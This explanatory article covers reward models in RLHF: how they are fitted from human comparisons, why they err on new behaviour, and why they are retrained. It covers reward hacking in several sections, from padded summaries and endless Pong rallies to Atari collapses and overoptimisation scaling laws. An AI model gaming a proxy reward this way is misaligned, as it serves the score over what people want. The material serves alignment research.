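# Retraining a reward model as the agent reaches new behaviour

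## What is a reward model, and how does it train an agent?

A reward model is a neural network that scores the behaviour of an AI system in place of a human judge. People train it on a limited number of human judgements, then use its scores to train the system on far more behaviour than anyone could judge by hand. Reward models are the central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods developers use to shape large language models and researchers have also applied to video games, robots and image generators. A reward model learns from behaviour the system has already shown, but training on its scores changes that behaviour, so people often retrain the reward model as they go.

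RLHF grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces RLHF's older roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

### Why learn a reward at all?

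In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that receives an observation of its environment at each step and chooses an action. It then receives a new observation and a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less in this total, so a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a little below 1. The agent isn't shown what to do, so it learns about the purpose of the task only through the reward.

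A video game's score can often serve as the reward, but most tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the method to modern neural networks, gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to write the reward as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what formula would identify a well-scrambled egg. A reward given only on success is easier to write but gives the agent little to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, but Kaufmann and colleagues warn that these are often given for behaviour that only tends to accompany success.

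The reward is usually a stand-in for what the designer wants. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a traffic simulator in which the designer wants short commutes and might reward high average speed. This choice is sensible because the two go together among ordinary human drivers. But an agent that controls some of the cars need not drive like a human, and it may find a way to raise the average speed that does nothing for commuters. Short commutes are the true reward in this example, and average speed is a proxy reward. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent does well on the proxy but badly on the true reward.

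People can also convey a goal by demonstrating the task. The agent can then imitate them or train on a reward inferred from the demonstrations, but this fails where no person can perform the behaviour, as with a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like a human one. People could instead watch the agent and give every reward themselves, but deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for them to judge. A learned reward model is a compromise in which people judge a small sample and the network predicts their judgements of everything else. Kaufmann and colleagues list practical advantages of learning the reward separately from training the agent. Engineers can fit the reward model with ordinary supervised learning and test it on its own, and the agent can practise on experience that nobody has labelled.

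A learned reward is still a proxy, though. It uses a network's prediction of what people would prefer in place of a formula the designer guessed.

### One cycle, step by step

Christiano and colleagues set out to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, among other behaviours. The policy starts out random, so the robot flails. The program shows a person two clips of this movement, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the clip that looks more like a backflip, marks the two as equally good, or reports that they can't be compared. The program discards pairs that can't be compared and stores the rest with the person's answers. A clear choice puts all the weight on the chosen clip, and a tie splits the weight evenly.

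The reward model is a network that takes in an observation and an action and outputs a number. It is trained by supervised learning on the comparisons collected so far. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to raise the sum of those numbers. The robot flails somewhat less, and clips of its new behaviour are used for more comparisons. Christiano and colleagues ran the acting, comparing and fitting at the same time, so that none had to wait for the others.

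The person compares clips instead of grading them because people find it much easier to be consistent when comparing than when grading. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports the same difficulty with text, where judges struggled to give consistent fine-grained marks.

### From preferences to scores

A comparison only identifies the better clip, while the agent needs a number. The bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden score r, and that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends on the two scores like this:

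$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

A clip's score, r, is the sum of the reward model's outputs over its steps. If clip A scores 1 higher than clip B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo points is an estimate of how often one beats the other.

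Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that these predictions match the recorded answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons in the dataset D:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B,\mu) \in D} \big[\, \mu(A) \log P(A \succ B) + \mu(B) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big]$$

Here μ is the weight that the person's answer put on each clip. The earlier pair, with a score difference of 1, adds −log 0.73, about 0.31, to the loss if the person preferred A, and −log 0.27, about 1.31, if the person preferred B. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is 0.27 in size if the person preferred A and 0.73 if the person preferred B. Training therefore changes the scores more in response to a comparison that the current reward model gets wrong than to one it gets right.

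People also sometimes make mistakes when judging, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. This caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95%, however large the difference in scores.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data cannot determine where zero lies, and engineers set it by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The choice starts to matter when people train several reward models in succession and want to compare their scores.

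The loss also depends only on the pairs in the dataset. For other behaviour, the scores depend on how the network generalises, and they can be badly wrong when the behaviour is unlike any that people compared.

### Games, robots and language models

Researchers have studied reward models mostly in two settings. In the first, the agent moves through an environment, and each action helps determine what it sees next. The standard examples are Atari video games, where the agent sees the screen and presses buttons, and simulated robots in the physics program MuJoCo, where it applies forces to joints. An agent that learns to survive longer in a game reaches screens that a beginner never sees, so new behaviour in this setting mostly means new situations.

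In the other setting, the agent is a language model. It receives a prompt, such as a Reddit post to summarise, and writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible responses. The reward model is usually a second language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number. In the work of Stiennon and colleagues, it scored only the finished summary. The prompts come from a fixed collection that the policy cannot change, but its responses may grow longer or more confident, or settle into a format that no one had produced when the judges made their comparisons.

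One concept covers both settings. The occupancy distribution of a policy describes how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues, who use the more common name "occupancy measure", define it for a policy π, a situation s and an action a as

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\Big]$$

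The term in brackets counts the visits, with later ones discounted, and the factor 1 − γ makes the distribution sum to 1. *AutoQD* (2025) explains that, under standard assumptions, policies and occupancy distributions correspond one to one, so the distribution completely describes how the agent behaves. For a language model that answers single prompts, the distribution is how often each prompt comes up times the probability of each response to it.

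The definition is useful because a policy's normalised return, its discounted total reward multiplied by 1 − γ, is just the average reward under this distribution:

$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

A reward model's mistakes matter in proportion to how often the policy encounters them. Suppose the reward model uses the same scale as the true reward but scores one kind of situation 10 points too high. If a policy spends a thousandth of its time in that kind of situation, the mistake raises its average score by 0.01. If it spends half its time there, the mistake raises the average by 5, even though the reward model hasn't changed. Training moves the policy towards situations that score well, including those scored too high by mistake.

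### The KL penalty

With language models, developers usually put a brake on this movement. They keep a copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning, the reference policy, and charge the new policy for departing from it. Ziegler and colleagues, for a prompt x and a response y, trained on the modified reward

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's score, π the current policy, ρ the reference policy and β a number that sets the strength of the brake. If the reference policy gives a response a probability of 1% and the current policy gives it 10%, the logarithm is log 10, about 2.3, and the response loses 2.3β from its score. Averaged over the current policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which researchers measure in nats, the unit that goes with natural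 logarithms. It is zero when the policies are identical. People often speak of "KL distance", although it is not a true distance. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty as of 2026.

The penalty is largest where the new policy gives high probability to responses that the reference policy would almost never give. Stiennon and colleagues used it to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training. Ziegler and colleagues write that it stops the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid" (r is the reward model).

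How strong a brake is it? The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a known form, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two responses are equally probable under the reference policy and the reward model scores one of them 1 point higher, the ideal policy gives that response about 7 times as often as the other when β = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as often when β = 0.1. The effect is the same whether the extra point is deserved or a mistake. The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it limits real improvements and exploited errors equally, and it does not correct the reward model's errors.

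The penalty also compares action probabilities and ignores where the actions lead, a limitation that Laidlaw and colleagues stress. This makes no difference for single responses to fixed prompts, where the actions lead to nothing beyond the response itself, but it can matter a lot in a game. An agent that takes one different turn and otherwise acts as before has barely changed its action probabilities, yet it may spend the rest of the episode in rooms that the reference policy never entered. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose penalising differences in occupancy instead. The game-playing and robot agents of Christiano and colleagues had no useful reference policy, because they started from random behaviour and had to move away from it.

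### New labels and relabelled experience

To retrain a reward model, developers pause the policy's training from time to time, draw fresh samples from the current policy (on-policy data), ask people to judge them, refit the reward model with the new judgements included, and resume training. Without retraining, they train the reward model once and freeze it, so the policy trains against fixed scores. Stiennon and colleagues present their procedure as three steps that developers can repeat, and Ziegler and colleagues call the version with continuing judgements "online data collection". Because the fresh samples come from the current policy's occupancy distribution, the new labels cover behaviour that the agent is producing now, including behaviour that did not exist when people made the first judgements. Schedules and other details vary considerably between systems.

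Retraining a reward model is different from relabelling, which updates the rewards stored with an agent's past experience. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep this experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. Each entry records a situation, an action, what happened next and the reward at the time. If the reward model has changed since then, the stored reward is out of date, and two identical moments can carry different rewards because they were recorded at different times. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a method for teaching simulated robots from preferences, fixes this by recomputing the reward of every entry in the buffer after each update of the reward model.

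Relabelling updates the rewards stored in the agent's replay buffer to match the current reward model. It requires only computation, with no human input, so it adds no information about what people want. If the newest reward model overrates some behaviour, relabelling copies the inflated score onto every stored instance of it. Correcting the score takes new evidence about that behaviour. In *PEBBLE*, this evidence comes from an earlier step in the same loop, where a teacher compares pairs of clips. The program then refits the reward model and relabels the buffer.

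## Why is a reward model wrong where the agent has not yet been?

A reward model can score new behaviour wrongly for three reasons. The early labels may fit several different rewards equally well. The model may have a low average error on the training data but a large error on something rare. And training the policy to get high scores tends to lead it to behaviour that the reward model overrates. Retraining on new labels can permanently resolve the ambiguity in the early ones, but the search for overrated behaviour starts again every time policy training resumes.

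### Early labels fit more than one reward

Suppose a language model writes summaries, and a judge gives each one 2 points per useful fact and subtracts 1 point per sentence. A summary with *a* useful facts and *b* sentences then has a true reward of 2*a* − *b*. For simplicity, the judge reports this score directly instead of comparing pairs of summaries. The early summaries happen to contain zero, one or two useful facts and the same number of sentences, so *a* = *b*. The reward model is a weighted sum, w₁*a* + w₂*b*.

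On these summaries the true reward is a and the reward model's output is (w₁ + w₂)a, so every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits perfectly. These pairs include the true weights (2, −1), but also (0, 1), which reward only length. The learning algorithm therefore determines which pair the model learns. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from weights of zero, ends at the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is (0.5, 0.5).

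Now the policy produces six sentences of padding with no facts (0, 6). The reward model gives this summary 0.5 × 6 = +3, although its true reward is −6. The best early summary, with two facts in two sentences, scores only 2, so training moves the policy towards padding. A million more labels on summaries like the early ones would not correct this, and a held-out test set of early summaries would show no error. A single label on the padded summary would determine both weights, since 6w₂ = −6 gives w₂ = −1, and w₁ = 2 because the weights sum to 1. If a judge only compared the padded summary with an empty one and preferred the empty one, we would learn that w₂ is negative but not its size. That would still be enough to rank the padded summary below every early summary.

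This ambiguity comes from the limited coverage of the comparisons, since comparisons can in principle carry enough information. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows this for judges who follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. If such judges compared every possible stretch of behaviour infinitely often, their answers would determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment. If they compared only complete episodes, the reward would be unconstrained in situations the agent cannot reach, and otherwise could vary only in ways that leave the best policy unchanged. Real comparisons cover only what a few early policies do, so the reward for anything else is unconstrained, much as it is for unreachable situations in the theorem. The learned values there depend mostly on the algorithm's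 inductive bias, its built-in preference for some fits over others, as Skalse and colleagues note for a reward carried over to a very different environment. In the summary example, that bias was a preference for small weights.

The same thing happens with less artificial rewards. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that predicted held-out preferences about as well as training preferences. But policies trained on those rewards scored very badly on the true reward, and the paper documents features that only happened to correlate with the true reward.

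A reward model can also be wrong because it is too simple. Suppose the true reward of a summary with x sentences is 6x − x², which rises until three sentences and then falls, but the reward model can only represent straight lines. The best line for summaries of zero, one and two sentences rises by 4 points per sentence and is within one point of the true reward for all three. At eight sentences, though, it predicts about +32, while the true reward is −16. The best line for summaries of six to eight sentences falls by 8 points per sentence. No line fits both groups well, so the best one depends on how long the policy's summaries currently are.

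Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this reasoning to neural reward models. They assume that the network generally cannot represent the human reward exactly, so the best fit to the first policy's responses generally differs from the best fit to a later policy's. Standard RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited labels and training. In overoptimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward stagnates or falls. They treat this as a result of distribution shift, the difference between the behaviour a reward model learned from and the behaviour it now has to score. They cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025), by Fluri and co-authors, among earlier work that takes this view. The argument about overly simple models presumably weakens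 as reward models grow and can fit almost anything, but the ambiguity in the padding example remains, because a more flexible model has more ways to fit the same labels.

### A small average error can hide a large one

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out data of the same kind as its training data. To see what such a check is worth after the policy has changed, write e(x) for the reward model's error on a piece of behaviour x, and p and q for the occupancy distributions of the training data and the new policy. Let w(x) = q(x)/p(x) be the density ratio, meaning how many times more often the new policy produces x than the training data contain it. If the training data give some probability to everything the new policy does, then

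$$\mathbb{E}_q|e| = \sum_x q(x)\,|e(x)| = \sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,|e(x)| = \mathbb{E}_p\big[w\,|e|\big]$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the root-mean-square values, so

$$\mathbb{E}_q|e| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[e^2]}$$

The second factor on the right is the root-mean-square error on the training distribution, which is roughly what a held-out test estimates. The first factor depends only on how far the policy has moved.

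A policy might spend half its time in a region that supplied 1 in 1,000 training samples. Inside the region w is 0.5/0.001 = 500, and outside it w is about 0.5. The mean of w² under the training data is 0.001 × 500² + 0.999 × 0.5², or about 250, so the multiplier is about 15.8. A root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the training data can then become an average error of about 1.6 under the policy. This happens when nearly all of the error is in the rare region. An error of 3.2 there and almost none elsewhere gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.1 on the training data, but the policy spends half its time there, so its average error is about 1.6. A test set of 1,000 samples drawn from the training distribution has a 37% chance of containing nothing from that region.

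Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove the corresponding bound for language models, assuming that the multiplier is finite and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. They split the multiplier into one factor for a change in the prompts and another for a change in the responses, so scores can still be unreliable for a policy that has hardly changed if users ask about different things from those in the labelled prompts. They acknowledge that the bound is difficult to use in practice because its squared error compares scores with the true reward, which preference labels do not normally reveal.

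The bound is an upper limit on the average error, and the actual error can be much lower. If the errors are spread evenly, the average stays at 0.1 whatever the new policy does. A limit of 1.6 also excludes nothing on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound does show that a good test result alone cannot rule out a large error under the new policy.

### How far does the KL penalty help?

A KL penalty can leave the multiplier large even when the reference policy supplied the labelled responses, as it often does. The KL divergence is the average of log w under the new policy, while the mean of w² under the training data equals the average of w under the new policy. The average of w is at least the exponential of the average of log w, so the multiplier, which is the square root of the mean of w², is at least e^(KL/2). At 10 nats it is at least 148. It can be much larger, because a few responses with enormous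 ratios add a lot to the average of w but little to the average of log w. The policy in the worked case has a KL divergence of only about 2.8 nats.

Bounded scores give a firmer limit. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when scores lie between 0 and 1, the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β makes each response at most e^(1/β) times as likely as before, and at least e^(−1/β) times as likely. The upper limit is about 7 for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. These are the factors from the previous section, and they cap the multiplier at 2.7 for β = 0.5 and 148 for β = 0.1.

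A low training error does not guarantee a good policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one good response and a group of bad ones. The good response has a true reward of 0 and the bad ones −1. The reward model scores the good one correctly but gives each bad one a positive score, say +1. If the starting policy produces a bad response once in a thousand times, the root-mean-square error is only 0.06. Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of a bad response by e^(1/β). With the same reward model and the same test error, bad responses make up 0.7% of the output at β = 0.5, about 13% at β = 0.2, and about 96% at β = 0.1.

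Lowering the training error helps little here. Bad responses make up more than half of the output once β falls below about 0.145. If they were a thousand times rarer at the start, the mean squared error would also be a thousand times smaller, but the threshold would only halve, to about 0.072.

A guarantee does exist in the other direction, for a fixed penalty and a sufficiently small error. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove one for regret, the shortfall of the trained policy against the best possible one, where J is the true reward minus the KL penalty:

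$$J(\pi_{\text{ideal}}) - J(\pi_{\text{trained}}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\; C \;\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})$$

The variance is taken over the labelled data and ignores any constant added to every score, which does no harm. C measures coverage along a path of policies that leads from the trained policy to the ideal one as the learned reward gradually turns into the true reward. It is the largest ratio, for any response and any policy on that path, between the response's probability under that policy and its probability in the labelled data. Because the ideal policy lies on the path, missing good responses weaken the guarantee as much as missing bad ones do. Nobody can compute C in advance, since it depends on the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues replace it with a worst case over all rewards close to the current reward model, but they admit that developers typically cannot verify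 that the true reward is among those rewards.

### Training selects the overestimates

Training selects the new policy using the reward model's scores, which biases the model's errors on that policy's responses. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) therefore emphasises the error on the response that optimisation picks rather than the average error.

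Suppose N responses are all equally good, and the reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average error is zero, but picking the highest score now means picking the largest error. For any positive number t,

$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i e_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t \max_i e_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t e_i}\big] = N e^{\,t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

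Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected largest error is at most (ln N)/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N).

| Responses searched | Expected largest error (in σ) | Ceiling, √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

This is the winner's curse, known to economists from auctions, where the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes it for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The same derivation works for a trained policy, with the KL divergence in place of ln N. If errors are normally distributed over the reference policy's responses, a policy 10 nats away can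 have an average error of at most σ√20, about 4.5σ. The multiplier in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound was at least 148 at that distance, so the possible error depends heavily on how the errors are distributed.

Responses usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for a related case, in which a developer repeatedly picks the best-measured of K changes to a system. If a share h² of any measured lead is real, the winner's expected measured lead over the average candidate is the sum of a real part, h²σκ, and an overstatement, (1 − h²)σκ. σ is the spread of the measurements, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws. For 100 candidates with a spread of 1, the expected measured lead is 2.5 points, of which 2 are real if h² = 0.8 and 0.5 if h² = 0.2.

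In this well-behaved case, searching harder still improves the true reward, but by less than the score rises. The true reward can fall if the policy gains score by giving up quality, as in the padding example, or if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while its true reward is no better than the reference policy's.

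Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that gives slightly more probability to responses with the very largest errors. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so that errors above 10,000 occur once in a hundred million responses. A policy that raises this to once in a thousand increases the average error by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. If errors were normally distributed, the same divergence could increase the average error by at most 0.14σ. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues show that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough makes the true reward arbitrarily high.

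Kwa and colleagues found that the scores two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of token sequences were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. These results are reassuring about tails, at least for these two fairly small models, but Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably violate the independence assumption.

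Khalaf and colleagues prove that under best-of-n the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, provided the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, which can be arranged by rescaling them. The true reward can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call this result the inevitability of reward hacking, but the theorem does not show that the true reward must fall, since it allows a rise throughout.

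A careful developer is unlikely to avoid these problems by using a proxy that is imperfect but safe, because of a theorem that Skalse and co-authors proved in a separate 2022 paper and that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates. Suppose the agent can vary its policy continuously, and the proxy distinguishes between at least some policies but is not equivalent to the true reward. Then there are two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, safe proxies that are not equivalent to the true reward do exist, under a mild condition. The theorem establishes only that the harmful pair exists, and training may never come near it.

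A model can still be wrong where data are sparse, even when it is checked on separate data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with an accurate, calibrated model, randomly assigned historical treatments and separate data for fitting and evaluation. The treatment the model ranks best still delivers none of its predicted benefit, because it lies in a region with little data.

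### Underrated behaviour goes unlabelled

Overrating and underrating do different kinds of damage. Let f be the true reward, g the reward model's score, x* the truly best choice and x̂ the choice with the highest score. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, show that for every possible choice x,

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat{x}) \;\le\; \big[f(x^*) - f(x)\big] + \big[f(x) - g(x)\big] + \max_z \big[g(z) - f(z)\big]$$

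This follows because no choice scores higher than x̂. The first two terms are small if there is at least one good choice that the reward model does not underrate by much, but the last is small only if the reward model overrates no choice. In the summary example, the early summary with two facts in two sentences makes the first two terms zero. The padded summary is overrated by 9 points, and choosing it loses 8 points of true reward.

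Buckman and colleagues also give a reason to expect the overrated choice to be bad. Most real tasks have a huge number of bad policies, fewer mediocre ones and very few good ones, so a roughly random error usually causes a bad policy to be ranked highest.

Within a single round of training, underrating is the milder fault, but over several rounds it can be harder to correct. When the reward model overrates something, the policy moves towards it, the next batch of samples includes it, and judges mark it down. Christiano and colleagues reported that collecting feedback during training kept their agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward (the next section describes what happened without it). Underrated behaviour isn't corrected this way. With the weights (0.5, 0.5), a summary that states two facts in one sentence scores 1.5 and a summary that states them in two sentences scores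 2, although their true rewards are 3 and 2. The policy therefore moves away from concise summaries, and none reach the judges. In this small example, a label on the padding would also correct the concise summary's score, because both errors come from the same two weights, but that isn't guaranteed with a neural network.

A learner can get stuck this way even in a very simple setting. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) considers an agent with two actions, worth 0.1 and 1, which initially estimates both at zero and always takes the action with the higher estimate. Its first choice is random, so half the time it picks the worse action. That action's estimate then rises above zero and stays there, so the agent never tries the better one and gets 0.9 less than it could every time it acts.

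Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that this bias, which psychologists call the hot stove effect, appears even when a learner samples a disappointing option less often instead of avoiding it completely. Suppose an option has an average payoff of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice, then takes ten more samples if the first two averaged above zero and only one more if they didn't. If the first two average +1, the expected final average is 1/6, but if they average −1, it is −2/3. Overall, the expected final average is −0.14, and the learner ends up with an average below zero 59% of the time. The bias fades as samples accumulate, but in RLHF each sample requires a human judgement.

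For language models, the KL penalty helps here because it stops the policy from abandoning any response. Under Wu and colleagues' limit, the ideal policy still produces an underrated response at no less than e^(−1/β) times its original rate, which is about one seventh of that rate for β = 0.5. Their algorithm also draws one response in each comparison from the reference policy. They prove that, without any special incentive to explore, its total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. However, the bound also contains the factor e^(1/β), so it offers little assurance when the penalty is weak.

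*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that if the reference policy rarely produces the best response, sampling only from the current policy can fail to find a near-optimal policy for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds. The proof covers a method that trains the policy directly on fresh preferences, without a separate reward model. Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the formula gives fewer than two rounds at β = 0.1 but about 134,000 at β = 0.01. With a penalty that weak, developers may have to seek out underrated behaviour deliberately, because the policy is unlikely to produce it for the judges.

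## What happens when the reward model is trained early and then left alone?

Christiano and colleagues tested this in 2017 by removing one part of their system at a time. One variant, "no online queries", collected every comparison at the start of training, while the normal version spread them over the whole run. In both versions, a program that knew the true reward answered the comparisons, always choosing the clip with the higher total, so human error played no part. On the simulated robots, each version used 700 comparisons, and the results are averages over 5 runs. On Atari, the normal version used 5,500 comparisons and the early-only version used 5,000, with 3 runs each.

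The agent did poorly when the reward model was trained only early on. The clearest example is Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth and one scores when the other misses. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

Christiano and colleagues blame the changing occupancy distribution. A reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward, and an agent that maximises this part can behave bizarrely. In Pong, the missing part was probably the value of scoring. A beginner misses the ball most of the time, so the early clips presumably contained many lost points and hardly any won ones. Comparing such clips shows that missing is bad but reveals little about what scoring is worth. The agent still learned something real, since drawing out every rally is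 better than losing it.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concluded that human feedback generally has to continue while the agent learns. This conclusion is broad, and the test behind it was harsh because the early labels came from an agent that could barely play. A reward model whose training data included skilled play might still work after being frozen.

### A frozen model from a successful run

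Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agents learned nine Atari games, starting from recordings of an expert player. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, with 500 at the start and the rest spread over 50 million training steps. For each game, they took the reward model from the most successful run, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

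A new agent trained with a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still being trained, even though having the finished model from the first step should have made its task easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward model's score rose while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model scored too highly.

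Adding data from late in training is not enough to make a reward model safe to freeze. The comparisons come from behaviour the first agent happened to show as it learned. The model could still have flaws that this agent never encountered, and a new agent that learns things in a different order may encounter them.

Another possible explanation is the length of time each reward model stayed fixed. The first agent's reward model changed every 100,000 steps, so a flaw could disappear before the agent had learned to exploit it. The new agent had 50 million steps to find the same flaw in the frozen model and keep exploiting it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but continuing to train the first agent on its own frozen reward model would have helped.

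Ibarz and colleagues suspect that some of the flaws were errors in the timing of the reward. Each comparison covers whole clips of 25 steps, so it doesn't identify which step earned the reward. Suppose the model rewards the agent when it approaches a treasure instead of when it picks the treasure up. An agent that walks straight to the treasure gets about the right total, but one that steps back and forth in front of it could collect the reward indefinitely.

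The other six games showed no such collapse. The three that failed are the ones Ibarz and colleagues added to the usual set because they are hard to explore. In two of them, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many comparisons are between two clips with no reward, and these comparisons carry little information.

With continued labelling, Ibarz and colleagues also saw the game score drop while the reward model's score rose, especially when some labels were wrong, but these drops were temporary. They found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped.

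### How the true reward rises and falls in language models

The Atari experiments show that a frozen reward model can fail, but not how the failure grows as training continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for language models. Tracking the true reward with human judges would have cost too much, so they ran a simulation in which a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced the judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and froze them. They then optimised a language model's responses against each frozen model and scored the results with the gold model.

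They optimised in two ways: best-of-n sampling, and reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each update. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

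The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α determines how fast the policy improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off.

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, with a gain of 1 point. It returns to its starting level at d = 4, or 16 nats, and beyond that the optimised responses are worse than the original ones. Halving β doubles the peak gain and moves the peak to 16 nats. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so 4 nats means picking the best of about 150 responses, and 16 nats the best of about 24 million. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the whole gain is gone at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

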